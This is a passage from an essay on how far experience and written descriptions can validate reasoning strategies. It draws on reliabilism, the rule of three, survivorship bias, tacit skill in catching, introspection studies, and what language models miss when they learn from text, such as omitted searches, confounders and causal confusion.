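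Bishop and Trout (2008), in *Strategic Reliabilism*, apply Goldman's idea to ways of reasoning instead of single beliefs. They judge a strategy by the share of its answers that are true across the problems a person can expect to face. A good strategy should also take little effort to use and help with problems that matter. For example, someone planning a house move should start from how long her earlier moves took, because adding up the time for each step leaves out the mishaps. In an earlier paper, *In praise of epistemic irresponsibility* (2000), Bishop argued that the most reliable strategies people can manage often violate standards that many philosophers set for good reasoning, such as coherence and fitting the evidence. This helps Su because it means a crude heuristic can be justified by its results.

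But a strategy can give mostly true verdicts and still have little value. If unsafe food is rare, a neighbour who never smells anything and calls all food safe will also be right nearly every time, but he will be wrong whenever the food is unsafe. The philosopher Stephen Stich raises a different problem, citing research in which HIV patients who were unrealistically optimistic coped better and fell ill more slowly. Bishop and Trout reply that good reasoning usually leads to good results, though not always. The record of a strategy that guides action therefore has to include the results of acting on it.

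A record of success also has to come from an independent check. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and therefore that the gauge was right. She soon has a perfect record for the gauge but no evidence that it works. The cook would make the same mistake if she counted milk as safe because it had smelled fine.

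### Which situations the record covers

The cook's rule works well for milk because the bacteria that sour it also make it smell. Many bacteria that cause food poisoning don't make food smell, so a jar of badly canned beans can smell normal and still contain botulinum toxin, which can kill. She could describe her successful rule as "eat what smells fine" or as "drink opened milk from this fridge if it smells fine". Both descriptions fit nearly everything she has done, but the broader one would also allow her to eat the beans.

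This is an instance of the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman regard as fatal to reliabilism (*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, 1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process she uses can be described as eyesight, as classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree through a solid obstruction, in this case glass. Each description covers a different set of cases, and reliability differs across those sets. A reliabilist needs a general principle for choosing which description counts, and it must give sensible verdicts without bringing in some other standard of justification.

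Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Very narrow categories fail too. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and declares the tree an elm because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, Jones's method, described as narrowly as possible, never leads to a mistake.

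Goldman replied that people judge reliability well enough without settling the matter. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it. Juan Comesaña argued that rival theories face a similar problem. Jack Lyons proposed that the right category is the exact procedure the mind carries out, plus any conditions that affect it, such as lighting. These replies may rescue reliabilism as a theory of justified belief, but they do not help the cook much. She smells milk and beans in the same way, and the rule fails for beans because of something in the jar rather than in her mind. Similarly, someone who has seen Geraldine shoot well from her usual spot still knows little about how well she shoots from the halfway line.

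Bishop and Trout's approach is more practical. They divide the problems a strategy applies to by features a person can detect beforehand, then check whether the strategy is reliable in each part. Colour vision is good in daylight and worse under artificial light, so people should trust it less there. The cook can likewise separate milk from leftovers and jars. Dividing the record this way leaves fewer trials in each part.

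### Clean records and rare disasters

How much does a clean record rule out? If a rule fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

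The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent, and no failures in 300 trials with about 1 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. An operation that kills one patient in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of killing none of the first 100.

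Suppose the cook's 300 items were 270 glasses of milk, 25 portions of leftovers and 5 jars of home-canned vegetables. The way she describes her rule then determines how much her record supports it:

| Food that smelled fine | Uses without illness | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All food | 300 | 1.0% |
| Opened milk | 270 | 1.1% |
| Cooked leftovers | 25 | 11.3% |
| Home-canned vegetables | 5 | 45.1% |

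The overall figure of 1 per cent is almost entirely about milk. The record offers almost no reassurance about the jars, which are the only items likely to kill her.

These figures are limits, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that treating a cautious limit as an estimate can lead to worse decisions. For example, a new operation might have had no deaths in 300 patients, while the old one has a known death rate of 0.5 per cent. A hospital that assumed a 1 per cent death rate for the new operation would keep the old one. But if the hospital had started by treating every death rate as equally likely, the average estimate after those 300 patients would be 1 in 302, or 0.33 per cent, which favours the new operation. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything one knows about the problem, and the cook would learn more from a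 page of microbiology than from five jars.

The number of trials she needs depends on how bad a failure would be. If each use of a rule gains *g* and each failure costs *L*, the rule breaks even at a failure rate of *g*/*L*. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3*L*/*g* trials without a failure. 300 trials are enough if a carton of milk is worth $2 and food poisoning costs her $200. She needs 1.5 million if the worst outcome is as bad as losing $1 million. Nobody lives long enough to collect that many, so personal experience can almost never validate a rule whose failures are rare but catastrophic.

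### Trials that share their luck

The calculation assumes independent trials, and the cook's 270 glasses came from 90 cartons. If one glass from a carton is safe, the other two probably are too. In the extreme case where all three always share the same fate, she has only 90 trials, and the limit rises from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent. More generally, if each group contains *m* trials whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials are worth roughly

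$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, her 270 glasses count as 135.

A strategy can have far fewer independent trials than users. If 300 families in a valley keep their valuables in the cellar and none of them loses anything in a dry year, that is one trial of the practice, not 300, because a single flood would have reached every cellar. Many human strategies have records like this. Millions of people may have followed the same rule about saving or farming, but they lived through the same few wars, droughts and financial crises.

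Copying can also make a rule seem better tested than it is. If a thousand people smell their milk because a cook told them to, their agreement with her adds no evidence that the rule works. Whether they get ill after drinking the milk is evidence, provided that they buy different milk and would report an illness. It is therefore a mistake to count believers rather than the separate occasions on which the rule could have failed.

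### Survival and "as if" optimisation

Some economists trust competition to find good rules without anyone counting trials. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) compared firms with an expert billiard player, who plays as if he had calculated every angle with a formula. The player does no such calculation, but he would not be an expert if he could not get much the same result. Friedman used the comparison to support his argument that competition weeds out firms that do not maximise profits, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had done the calculations. A critic in Evonomics recalls being dumbfounded by the comparison, but the students who built faster wheels also succeeded without knowing the theory.

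Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed how much selection can achieve without intelligence. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road. An observer might credit these drivers with foresight, although they chose the road by chance.

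Alchian argues that a firm survives if it makes a profit, and that it makes a profit if it does better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race in which everyone is loafing. This is weaker than the view Econlib's biography attributes to him, that surviving firms come close to maximising profits. If the bakeries in a town earn 5, 2 and −1, the first two survive, even if a pricing rule that nobody has tried would earn 12. Trial and error is not guaranteed to find the best rule either. Alchian compares it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

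Even if someone eventually tries a better rule, competition may take too long to spread it. Alchian accepted that survivors may move towards the optimum if conditions stay the same for a very long time. But a bakery that grows 2 per cent a year faster than its rival needs 35 years to double in size relative to it, and by then the town may have changed. Decades of competition were not enough for football coaches and Go players to adopt better rules.

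Survivors may also owe their success to luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins all day, and each pair stops once the early winner loses his lead. Around a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. We need to know how many started before we can tell from a long run of success whether the survivors have any skill.

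Taking risks makes this worse. Imagine 1,000 firms that bet everything they own once a year for five years, each time with an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. About 31 survive, each 32 times its original size. Another 1,000 firms grow by a steady 5 per cent a year, and all of them survive, 28 per cent larger. The firms that gambled have gained nothing as a group, but anyone who studied only the biggest firms would conclude that firms should bet everything.

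Alchian thought that many business conventions, such as standard mark-ups, began as imitations of successful firms. Following them spares a manager from making a decision that others might later call inexcusable. People call a manager reckless if he breaks a convention and fails, though they would have called him an innovator if he had succeeded. A convention can therefore last because it protects the people who follow it from blame, even if it no longer earns money.

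### Rules whose reasons nobody remembers

Edmund Burke defended tradition in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) by arguing that each person's stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that groups whose rules served them well grew and attracted imitators, so the surviving rules reflect more experience than any member of the group could know or put into words. In 1929 the writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would not let him remove it until he could explain what it was for.

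Rare disasters provide the best argument for this kind of deference. Suppose the cook's grandmother always boiled home-canned beans for ten minutes before anyone tasted them, and never knew why. The cook thinks boiling spoils the beans, skips it 100 times and is never ill. She has shown only that the risk is probably below 3 per cent a jar, and for a deadly poison even 1 in 10,000 could be too high. Boiling destroys botulinum toxin. The grandmother's rule may go back to a death in another family long ago, evidence that the cook could not have gathered herself.

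Bishop and Trout make the argument more precise by holding that a person has acquired a strategy properly if she got it through a kind of process that tends to produce reliable strategies. Whether inheriting a rule from one's grandmother qualifies depends on how broadly we describe the process, which is the generality problem again. Inherited rules about preparing food may be very reliable, but families have handed down ways of reading omens just as faithfully, and the villagers who consult diviners are also following a tradition.

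Critics of deference have other objections. Traditions contradict one another, so they cannot all be right. A rule may have served those who enforced it and harmed those who had to obey it. Conditions change, and a fence built to keep in cattle is only an obstacle once the cattle have gone. If people always obey a rule, they never see what would happen without it, so a bad rule can survive in the same way that a false belief does under the hot stove effect. Chesterton's condition may also be impossible to meet, because some customs began by accident and others had reasons that nobody recorded.

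A defender can concede much of this. Chesterton asked the reformer to investigate, and he would be satisfied to learn that the cattle have gone. Hayek thought that people could criticise and improve individual rules as long as they relied on the rest. How much deference is reasonable then depends on how much of a burden the rule is and whether a mistake could be undone. Boiling food for ten minutes is a small burden for protection against a fatal poison. A custom that keeps girls out of school does enormous harm every year, so its defenders should give a good reason for keeping it now.

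Even when it is wise to defer to a rule, that is a reason to keep the rule until someone has investigated it, not a reason to believe it is close to the best. Boiling beans for generations taught cooks nothing about pressure canning, which gets hot enough to kill the spores that produce botulinum toxin.

### A checklist for claims of validation

Anyone who says that experience has validated a strategy should be able to state five things. The cook can state them for milk once she stops claiming that her rule works for all food, although for alternatives she can only say that she hasn't compared her rule with any yet. Su's claim about human thinking strategies leaves most of the five unspecified.

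| What to state | The cook's rule for milk | Su's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Not falling ill | "Living better", with no measure |
| Environment | Opened milk from her own fridge | Real environments in general |
| Alternatives | Discarding milk four days after opening, not yet tried | None named |
| Number of independent trials | Between 90 and 270 | Not counted |
| Worst outcome | Usually a few days of illness | Not stated |

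## What people can say about their own strategies

The cook can say what her rule is, even if she describes it too broadly. An AI system that learns from text depends on people being able to do this, since it receives only what they write down. But many people can't describe the strategies they use, and some sincerely describe the wrong ones.

### What catchers don't know about catching

The outfielder who controls the angle of her gaze is a good test case because anyone can notice whether their own gaze is moving up or down. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied balls thrown straight at the catcher, who only has to decide whether to move forwards, move backwards or stand still. If the ball will reach her at eye level, the angle at which she looks up keeps increasing until it arrives, even while the ball is falling, quickly at first and then more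 slowly. If the ball will land in front of her, the angle rises and then falls. If it will go over her head, the angle rises faster and faster towards the end. Earlier studies had found that people running to catch a ball adjust their speed so that the angle keeps rising at a decreasing rate.

Reed and his colleagues asked 18 people, all of whom considered themselves above average at ball games, how they would know where to go for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics graduate student who was trying to work out the answer from first principles and got the angle's role wrong. Some of the others credited experience but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they looked for the highest point of the ball's flight and ran forwards if it was closer to the thrower than to them. They can't be doing this, because people start running the right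 way before the ball reaches its highest point, and someone facing the ball cannot see when it gets there, since her gaze keeps rising smoothly. Air resistance also makes the flight lopsided, so the highest point would be a poor guide.

In a second experiment, the researchers explained what the angle of gaze was and asked 24 students how it would change during five different throws. Accuracy reached 98 per cent for throws the students could not catch at eye level, but was only 28 per cent for the one they could. They were about equally confident about every throw. Most thought their gaze would rise and fall with the ball, and skilled players did no better than people who rarely played. The three judges who scored these free answers agreed only weakly, at 0.21 on the paper's own measure, where 1 is perfect.

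In the last experiment, nine students caught balls while thinking about their angle of gaze, and after each throw they picked one of seven descriptions of how it had changed, rather than answering freely. Film of each student's catch closest to eye level showed the angle rising at a decreasing rate. One of the nine picked that description. Six said that the angle had risen and then stayed constant, which is nearly right, since the rise does slow down. The other two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment, when it had actually kept rising. Nine people is a small sample, but they had a good chance of answering correctly, since they were thinking about the angle and the right description was among the options.

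Reed and colleagues suggest that people imagine the flight from the side, where the ball goes up and comes down, and assume that their gaze rises and falls too. This would also explain why they were right about the other throws, for which the mistaken theory gives the correct answer. The knowledge that guides their running may have no verbal form. In 2003 McLeod and a colleague simulated the evolution of small neural networks that ran to catch balls. After about 50 generations, the successful networks controlled the angle as people do, although nobody had given them a rule.

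### Keeping the angle constant

The best-known description of the catcher's strategy comes from Gigerenzer, who tells the fielder to keep the angle of gaze constant as she runs. This differs from what researchers measured, though Gigerenzer specifies that this version is for a ball already high in the air. For a ball still climbing, he says the fielder should make its image rise at a constant rate, which is close to Chapman's rule about the tangent.

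The qualification matters a great deal. Suppose a ball travels 15 metres in 3 seconds, and a fielder is standing exactly where it will land. Ignoring air resistance, she could catch it without moving. But suppose that after one second she decides to hold her angle of gaze constant.

| Seconds after the throw | Angle if she stands still | Where she must be to hold the angle at 44° |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44° | At the landing point |
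| 1.5 | 56° | 3.75 m behind it |
| 2.0 | 63° | 5 m behind it |
| 2.5 | 68° | 3.75 m behind it |
| 3.0 | 71° | At the landing point |

She would reach the ball, but she would have to set off backwards at 10 metres a second and arrive running forwards at the same speed. Few people can run that fast even forwards. If she started holding the angle constant only in the last second, she would make a detour of about 60 centimetres and run no faster than 2.5 metres a second. So the popular wording is a tolerable approximation late in the flight but impossible to follow early on.

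A fielder who acted on what most of the students believed, and ran so that her gaze went up and then down, would do even worse, because the ball would land in front of her every time. People catch balls well because they don't act on what they believe about catching. Reed and his colleagues suggest that this is why skilled movement has to be protected from conscious theories.

### Running a sugar factory

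Catching is a physical skill, so perhaps it is unsurprising that people can't explain it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found a similar gap in tasks that involve only decisions. In one of them, a person manages a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce each month, and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. The program calculates output as

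$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

where P_t is this month's output in thousands of tons, W_t is the number of workers in hundreds, and ε is a random −1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the random part, a manager whose factory made 5,000 tons last month should hire 700 workers. This gets her to 9,000 tons, and she may conclude that 700 is the right number. But if she hires 700 again, output falls back to 5,000.

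The best strategy, choosing the number halfway between last month's output and the target, fits into one sentence. Yet practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about how the systems worked. Instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

In 1989 William Stanley, Robert Mathews and colleagues tested verbal knowledge more directly. Learners practised a task of this kind and stopped at intervals to explain to someone else how to do it. Their own control improved well before their explanations helped others much, but with enough practice they did give useful instructions. The gap between skill and explanation may therefore be partly a delay, and a person's account after a thousand trials could be much more useful than their account after fifty.

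The questions may also have underestimated what people knew. A good manager keeps the factory close to 9,000 tons and rarely sees what happens at 2,000, so she has little to say when a researcher asks about it. Later experiments supported this explanation by finding that people who controlled a system well had seen fewer of its possible changes. Other research challenges the idea of a separate, unspoken kind of knowledge. Perruchet and Amorim (1992), in *Conscious knowledge and changes in performance in sequence learning*, trained people to respond quickly to signals that came in a repeating order. Tests of recall and recognition showed that the participants had acquired reliable explicit knowledge of parts of the sequence.

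In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that people's ability to state what they had learned depended heavily on how obvious the link was between a decision and its effect. In the sugar factory task, that link is hard to see because each month's output also depends on the previous month's.

### Two proverbs for every occasion

Some strategies are easy to put into words, but the descriptions leave out when to use them. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) observed that proverbs usually come in contradictory pairs, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost." Proverbs therefore work very well for justifying a decision someone has already made, but they give little help in making one.

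Simon thought the management theory of his day had the same defect. One accepted principle was that a manager should supervise only a few people, perhaps six. Another, equally plausible, was that a matter should pass through as few levels of management as possible. An office of 216 clerks needs three layers of managers if each supervises six people, but only two if each supervises fifteen. The office cannot follow both principles fully, and neither provides a way to work out how much extra delay closer supervision is worth. Writers had recommended limits of three, five and even eleven people without explaining how they arrived at them. To illustrate the conflict, Simon wrote two sensible-sounding reports on the same small health department. In one he recommended adding a chief inspector and a head nurse so that the health officer had fewer people to supervise, and in the other he recommended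 abolishing both jobs to cut red tape.

Simon thought that almost everything in the principles could be saved if people treated each one as a consideration to weigh. He pointed out that closet space matters in a house, but nobody should design a house to maximize it. He wanted research into the conditions under which each principle applies. Auer (2021), in *Proverbs of administration at 75*, objects that Simon's own standard, efficiency, neglects the democratic purposes of public administration. This is a fair complaint, and it shows that a proverb also leaves out the goal it serves.

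The missing conditions can be quite specific. Suppose a house buyer can pay $500 for a survey that has a 5 per cent chance of saving her from a $40,000 repair. The survey is worth $2,000 to her on average, so she should look before she leaps. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that another buyer takes the house while she waits, and losing it would cost her $30,000, then the expected cost of waiting is $3,000 and she should skip the survey. An experienced buyer may judge this well without doing the sum. If she passes on only the proverb, she leaves out how to tell when it applies, which took her years to learn.

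### Reporting how one chooses

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. *The limits of introspection* quotes them as saying that people explain their choices accurately when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause, and inaccurately otherwise. On this view, someone explaining her own choice is guessing much as a bystander would. Experiments on "choice blindness" seem to support this. Some people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, and then give reasons for choosing what they received.

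Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) obtained much more encouraging results in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They asked Americans to choose a home to rent from each of 100 pairs, using a table that compared nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards the participants reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single feature, treating all the features they cared about as equally important, or noting only which home was better on each feature, not by how much. The researchers then worked out which weights and which method best fitted the choices.

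The average correlation between reported and fitted weights, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method. Just over a third identified it completely for homes and 47 per cent did for films, compared with 17 per cent for random guesses.

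To test whether people were guessing as a bystander would, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers were less accurate, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore knew something about their own choices that an observer could not work out from the choices alone. Memories of past choices might explain part of the difference, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

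These results surprised specialists. The 147 decision researchers who predicted the correlation for homes gave an average answer of 0.44, and only three went as high as 0.80. Some earlier studies had reached more pessimistic conclusions because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of people did, and assuming the wrong method can easily make an honest report look false.

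The conditions favoured self-knowledge. The table named every feature, each choice took at least seven seconds, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. People viewing a real flat don't get a list of everything that might influence them, such as the smell of the stairwell or the agent's charm. Individuals' accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate, so, as with the catchers, people's belief that they understand themselves is a poor guide to whether they do.

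### Passing on a game in writing

An accurate report helps other people only if they can act on it. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, using ten simple video games in which coloured blocks stood for things such as monsters, keys and doors. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message she had received and passed it on. Part of her bonus depended on how well the next player did.

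Players in the first generation completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later generations also needed fewer key presses to win a level. In most games, the chains made about as much progress per life as a separate group who played alone with unlimited lives. A newcomer with two lives and a message could therefore get roughly as far as a lone player who had used as many lives as the whole chain.

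Messages typically grew from two sentences to six, but length by itself made no difference. The next player did better when the message explained concretely how the game worked or what to do, for example that yellow squares can be changed back, or that the player should reach the green square. General strategic advice was associated with a smaller benefit. Admissions of ignorance and stories about the writer's own experience had no clear effect. The evidence for the overall improvement is much firmer than the evidence for this ranking of sentence types, because Tessler and colleagues sorted the sentences with a language model, GPT-3, that matched human labels about 79 per cent of the time, and they did not assign the types at random.

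Editing was probably important too. Successful players changed the messages more, while a player who failed could pass on a good message almost unchanged, so one bad turn did not erase what earlier players in the chain had learned. The students who wrote down theories of the wheel had a harder job, because nobody can see how a wheel's distribution of weight affects its speed just by watching it, whereas a game player can see that a monster has killed her.

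### Instructions worked out by a computer

A description of a strategy can come from algorithms instead of the person who uses the strategy. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, started with strategies that a computer had calculated for planning problems like the spider's web. One algorithm turned examples of a strategy into a logical formula, and another turned the formula into a list of steps. A dictionary the researchers had written for each task then translated the list into English.

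The form of the description had a large effect on how closely and how quickly people followed the strategy. The researchers described the same strategy to two groups of 21 people. One group got a flowchart for checking whether a step they were considering was allowed, and the other got two sentences on what to click and when to move on. People with the flowchart followed the strategy in 69 per cent of their clicks and took 32 seconds a round, while people with the two sentences followed it in 85 per cent and took 21 seconds. In an earlier experiment, where people had neither description, only 31 per cent of clicks matched the strategy.

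In a second experiment, 109 people planned road trips and chose one of three mortgages, and about half of them saw advice that they were free to ignore. The mortgage advice was to check the longest-term interest rates first, and to stop after seeing all of them or finding the lowest possible rate. People who saw it picked the cheapest mortgage 81 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who didn't. Similar advice about checking the most distant hotels first raised the average road-trip score from 237 to 276, even though people followed it in only half of their searches.

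This is good evidence that a few plain sentences can convey a planning strategy, but Becker and colleagues first tried several wordings in pilot studies and kept the ones that people followed best. They also accept that some optimal strategies may be too complicated to describe in words, and that they do not know whether people understood the advice or simply obeyed it.

That last uncertainty matters when conditions change. One mortgage had average rates of 2.5 per cent in the first year, 1.5 per cent for the next five years and 0.5 per cent for the 25 years after that. The rates on a second mortgage rose from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent over the same periods. The first is cheaper for someone who keeps the loan to the end, because its long-term rate is lower. But if the amount owed stays roughly the same, the second costs less for anyone who sells the house within seven years. The advice does not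 mention this, so a buyer who merely obeyed it would have no reason to wonder whether it suited her plans.

People can also learn a computed strategy through practice with feedback. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor that gave learners some of the feedback a written rule leaves out, by praising good planning steps and making learners wait after bad ones. Practice with the tutor worked better than conventional training, and the benefits lasted and carried over to a harder task.

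### What makes a strategy easy to describe

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people who think aloud report the information they are attending to in short-term memory. This fits most of the evidence well. Someone comparing two kitchens and a player who needs a key to open a door both attend to things that already have names. A catcher attends to the ball and doesn't need to think about the angle. But the boundary between what people can and cannot report is not fixed. In *Introspecting visual biases*, people who briefly saw an array of dots could judge whether they had guessed too high or too low. Psychologists had widely assumed that people could not detect this kind of error by introspection.

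So people are likely to describe their strategy accurately if it uses clues they can name and proceeds in separate steps, and if they can check whether a reader succeeds with it. They are much less likely to do so if it depends on continuous small adjustments, though researchers may still be able to describe it. Chapman found the catcher's rule by doing physics, and the halfway rule for the sugar factory follows from the factory's equation. The usefulness of such descriptions depends on the reader. A fielder can't do much with a rule about the tangent of an angle, but an engineer could program a robot to follow it.

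Anyone can state the thinking strategies that Su wants to give to AI systems, and they resemble Simon's proverbs more than catching. "Look for more information when your view is too narrow" includes a condition, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a view is too narrow or when to stop looking. This omission is serious because people struggle with that kind of judgement, as the players in the gambling experiments did when they had to pick a strategy for each round.

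## What text leaves out, and what language models learn from it

Suppose a doctor describes her strategy accurately, writing, "I gave the patient treatment A, and he recovered within a week." A reader who wants to help her own patients still lacks several pieces of information.

| What is missing | In the doctor's note | Could she have written it down? |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions she saw | How ill the patient was | Yes, if she was aware of them |
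| Failed attempts | Two earlier treatments that did nothing | Yes, but writers often skip them |
| The search that led to the answer | The diagnoses she considered and rejected | In part |
| Results of actions not taken | What treatment B would have done | No, because nobody saw them |
| Consequences of the reader's own actions | What A will do to the reader's patients | No, because they haven't happened yet |

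A language model that learns from text faces all of these gaps, and it also has no descriptions of the strategies that people can't put into words.

Writers also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this reporting bias in 2013. In the text they examined, "murdered" was far more common than "blinked", although people blink thousands of times a day and very few ever commit a murder. In 2020 Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that language models partly make up for the bias by generalising from related facts, but also overestimate how likely very rare events are. Descriptions of strategies have the same gaps. A recipe writer tells the cook to fry the onions for ten minutes and doesn't mention stopping if the pan starts smoking. Anyone who has cooked before would stop anyway, but a machine that follows the recipe literally might keep frying.

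### The search behind an answer

Even careful writing, such as a mathematics textbook, usually leaves out the failed attempts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) gives the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A finite number of points lie on a plane, no three of them on the same straight line. A line turns clockwise about one point until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. Can one choose the first point and the first line so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely many times?

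The answer is yes, and the proof is short. The turning line starts on one point, with about half of the other points on each side. It keeps this split as it turns and changes pivot, and in a full turn it takes every direction. Any chosen point also has a line through it that splits the points in the same way. When the turning line is parallel to this one, the two must coincide, because two separate parallel lines can't both produce the same split. So the turning line passes through the chosen point.

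Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools, such as the outline that encloses all the points, without success. The successful ones experimented with the geometry until they understood it. The proof is easy to find online, but Xiang and colleagues report that there is little or no discussion of why the standard tools fail. A reader of the proof learns that the halving line works, but not how anyone came to think of it.

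School algebra is different, because the steps in the textbook are the steps people use to solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues therefore propose that models trained on written solutions should handle simple problems but struggle with those that require a search. On a set of contest problems they cite, ordinary language models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones. OpenAI's o1 models, which work at greater length before answering, did better, and their lead mostly grew with the difficulty of the problem. That fits the theory, but hard problems may just need more computation, whatever the training text contained. Developers also found a way to train models to search without records of human searches. With reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, a model can produce its own searches and keep the kinds that work.

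Another remedy is to reconstruct the missing thoughts. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. They had the model GPT-4o-mini add the background knowledge and reasoning that writers had left out of mathematical web pages. For example, one page on a statistical method included the instruction to centre the data first, and GPT-4o-mini added an explanation of what goes wrong otherwise. The researchers then continued pretraining a small, 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded pages. It solved 25.4 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 5.7 per cent for a version trained on the original pages and 19.4 per cent for one trained on step-by-step paraphrases.

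Paraphrasing alone therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the improvement, and the inferred thoughts added another 6 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of mathematics, since it is much stronger than the model it was helping to train. But the small model also improved over at least three rounds when it wrote the missing thoughts itself, after a little initial help. Reasoning that a text leaves out is partly recoverable because the finished text limits what the reasoning could have been, but missing events are much harder to recover. For example, a model may work out why a doctor would choose treatment A, but not whether she had tried something else the week before.

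### The treatment that looks better

Missing conditions can do more harm than missing reasoning, because they can make accurate records point to the wrong action. Suppose that half of all cases of an illness are mild and half are severe, and that two treatments have these cure rates:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Everyone, if all patients get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 90% | 20% | 55% |
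| Treatment B | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Suppose experienced doctors treat equal numbers of mild and severe cases, giving treatment A to the mild ones and B to the severe ones. This is the best policy available, and it cures 75 per cent of patients. Their records list only the treatment and the outcome, with a cure rate of 90 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. A reader who concludes that A is better and gives it to everyone will cure 55 per cent of her patients. She would have cured 70 per cent by giving everyone B. If she instead copies the doctors as closely as the records allow, giving each treatment to a random half of her patients, she will cure 62.5 per cent.

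Statisticians call severity a confounder here because it influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. More records would not help, since a million would show the same 90 and 60 per cent. Occasional departures from the doctors' rule would not help much either. If the doctors gave the other treatment to one patient in ten of each kind, the records would show 83 per cent for A and 62 per cent for B, which is still misleading.

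If the records included severity, the reader could copy the doctors exactly and cure 75 per cent. But if supplies of A ran out, she would not know from the records that B cures 80 per cent of mild cases, because doctors who follow the rule never give B to a mild case.

Her own results would correct part of the mistake. Among her first 20 patients she would expect 18 cures with A and get about 11, so she might soon turn to B. To reach 75 per cent she would also have to notice that nearly all her failures with A were severe cases. The doctors knew this but didn't write it down. The example supports Su's claim that descriptions of a strategy can lack the feedback that made it work, and shows how a reader could recover some of that feedback.

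### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model that learns from such records and then acts can also go wrong about its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. The records of the expert leave out this knowledge and show only that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. A model that learns this pattern forecasts the expert perfectly. But when the model has to choose a box itself, it can only guess. It then predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half, because it treats its own guess as a choice made by someone who knew the answer.

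The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two situations apart. P(cure | A) is the chance of a cure among patients to whom the doctors chose to give A. P(cure | do(A)) is the chance if someone gives A without regard to severity:

$$P(\text{cure} \mid A) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{cure} \mid do(A)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

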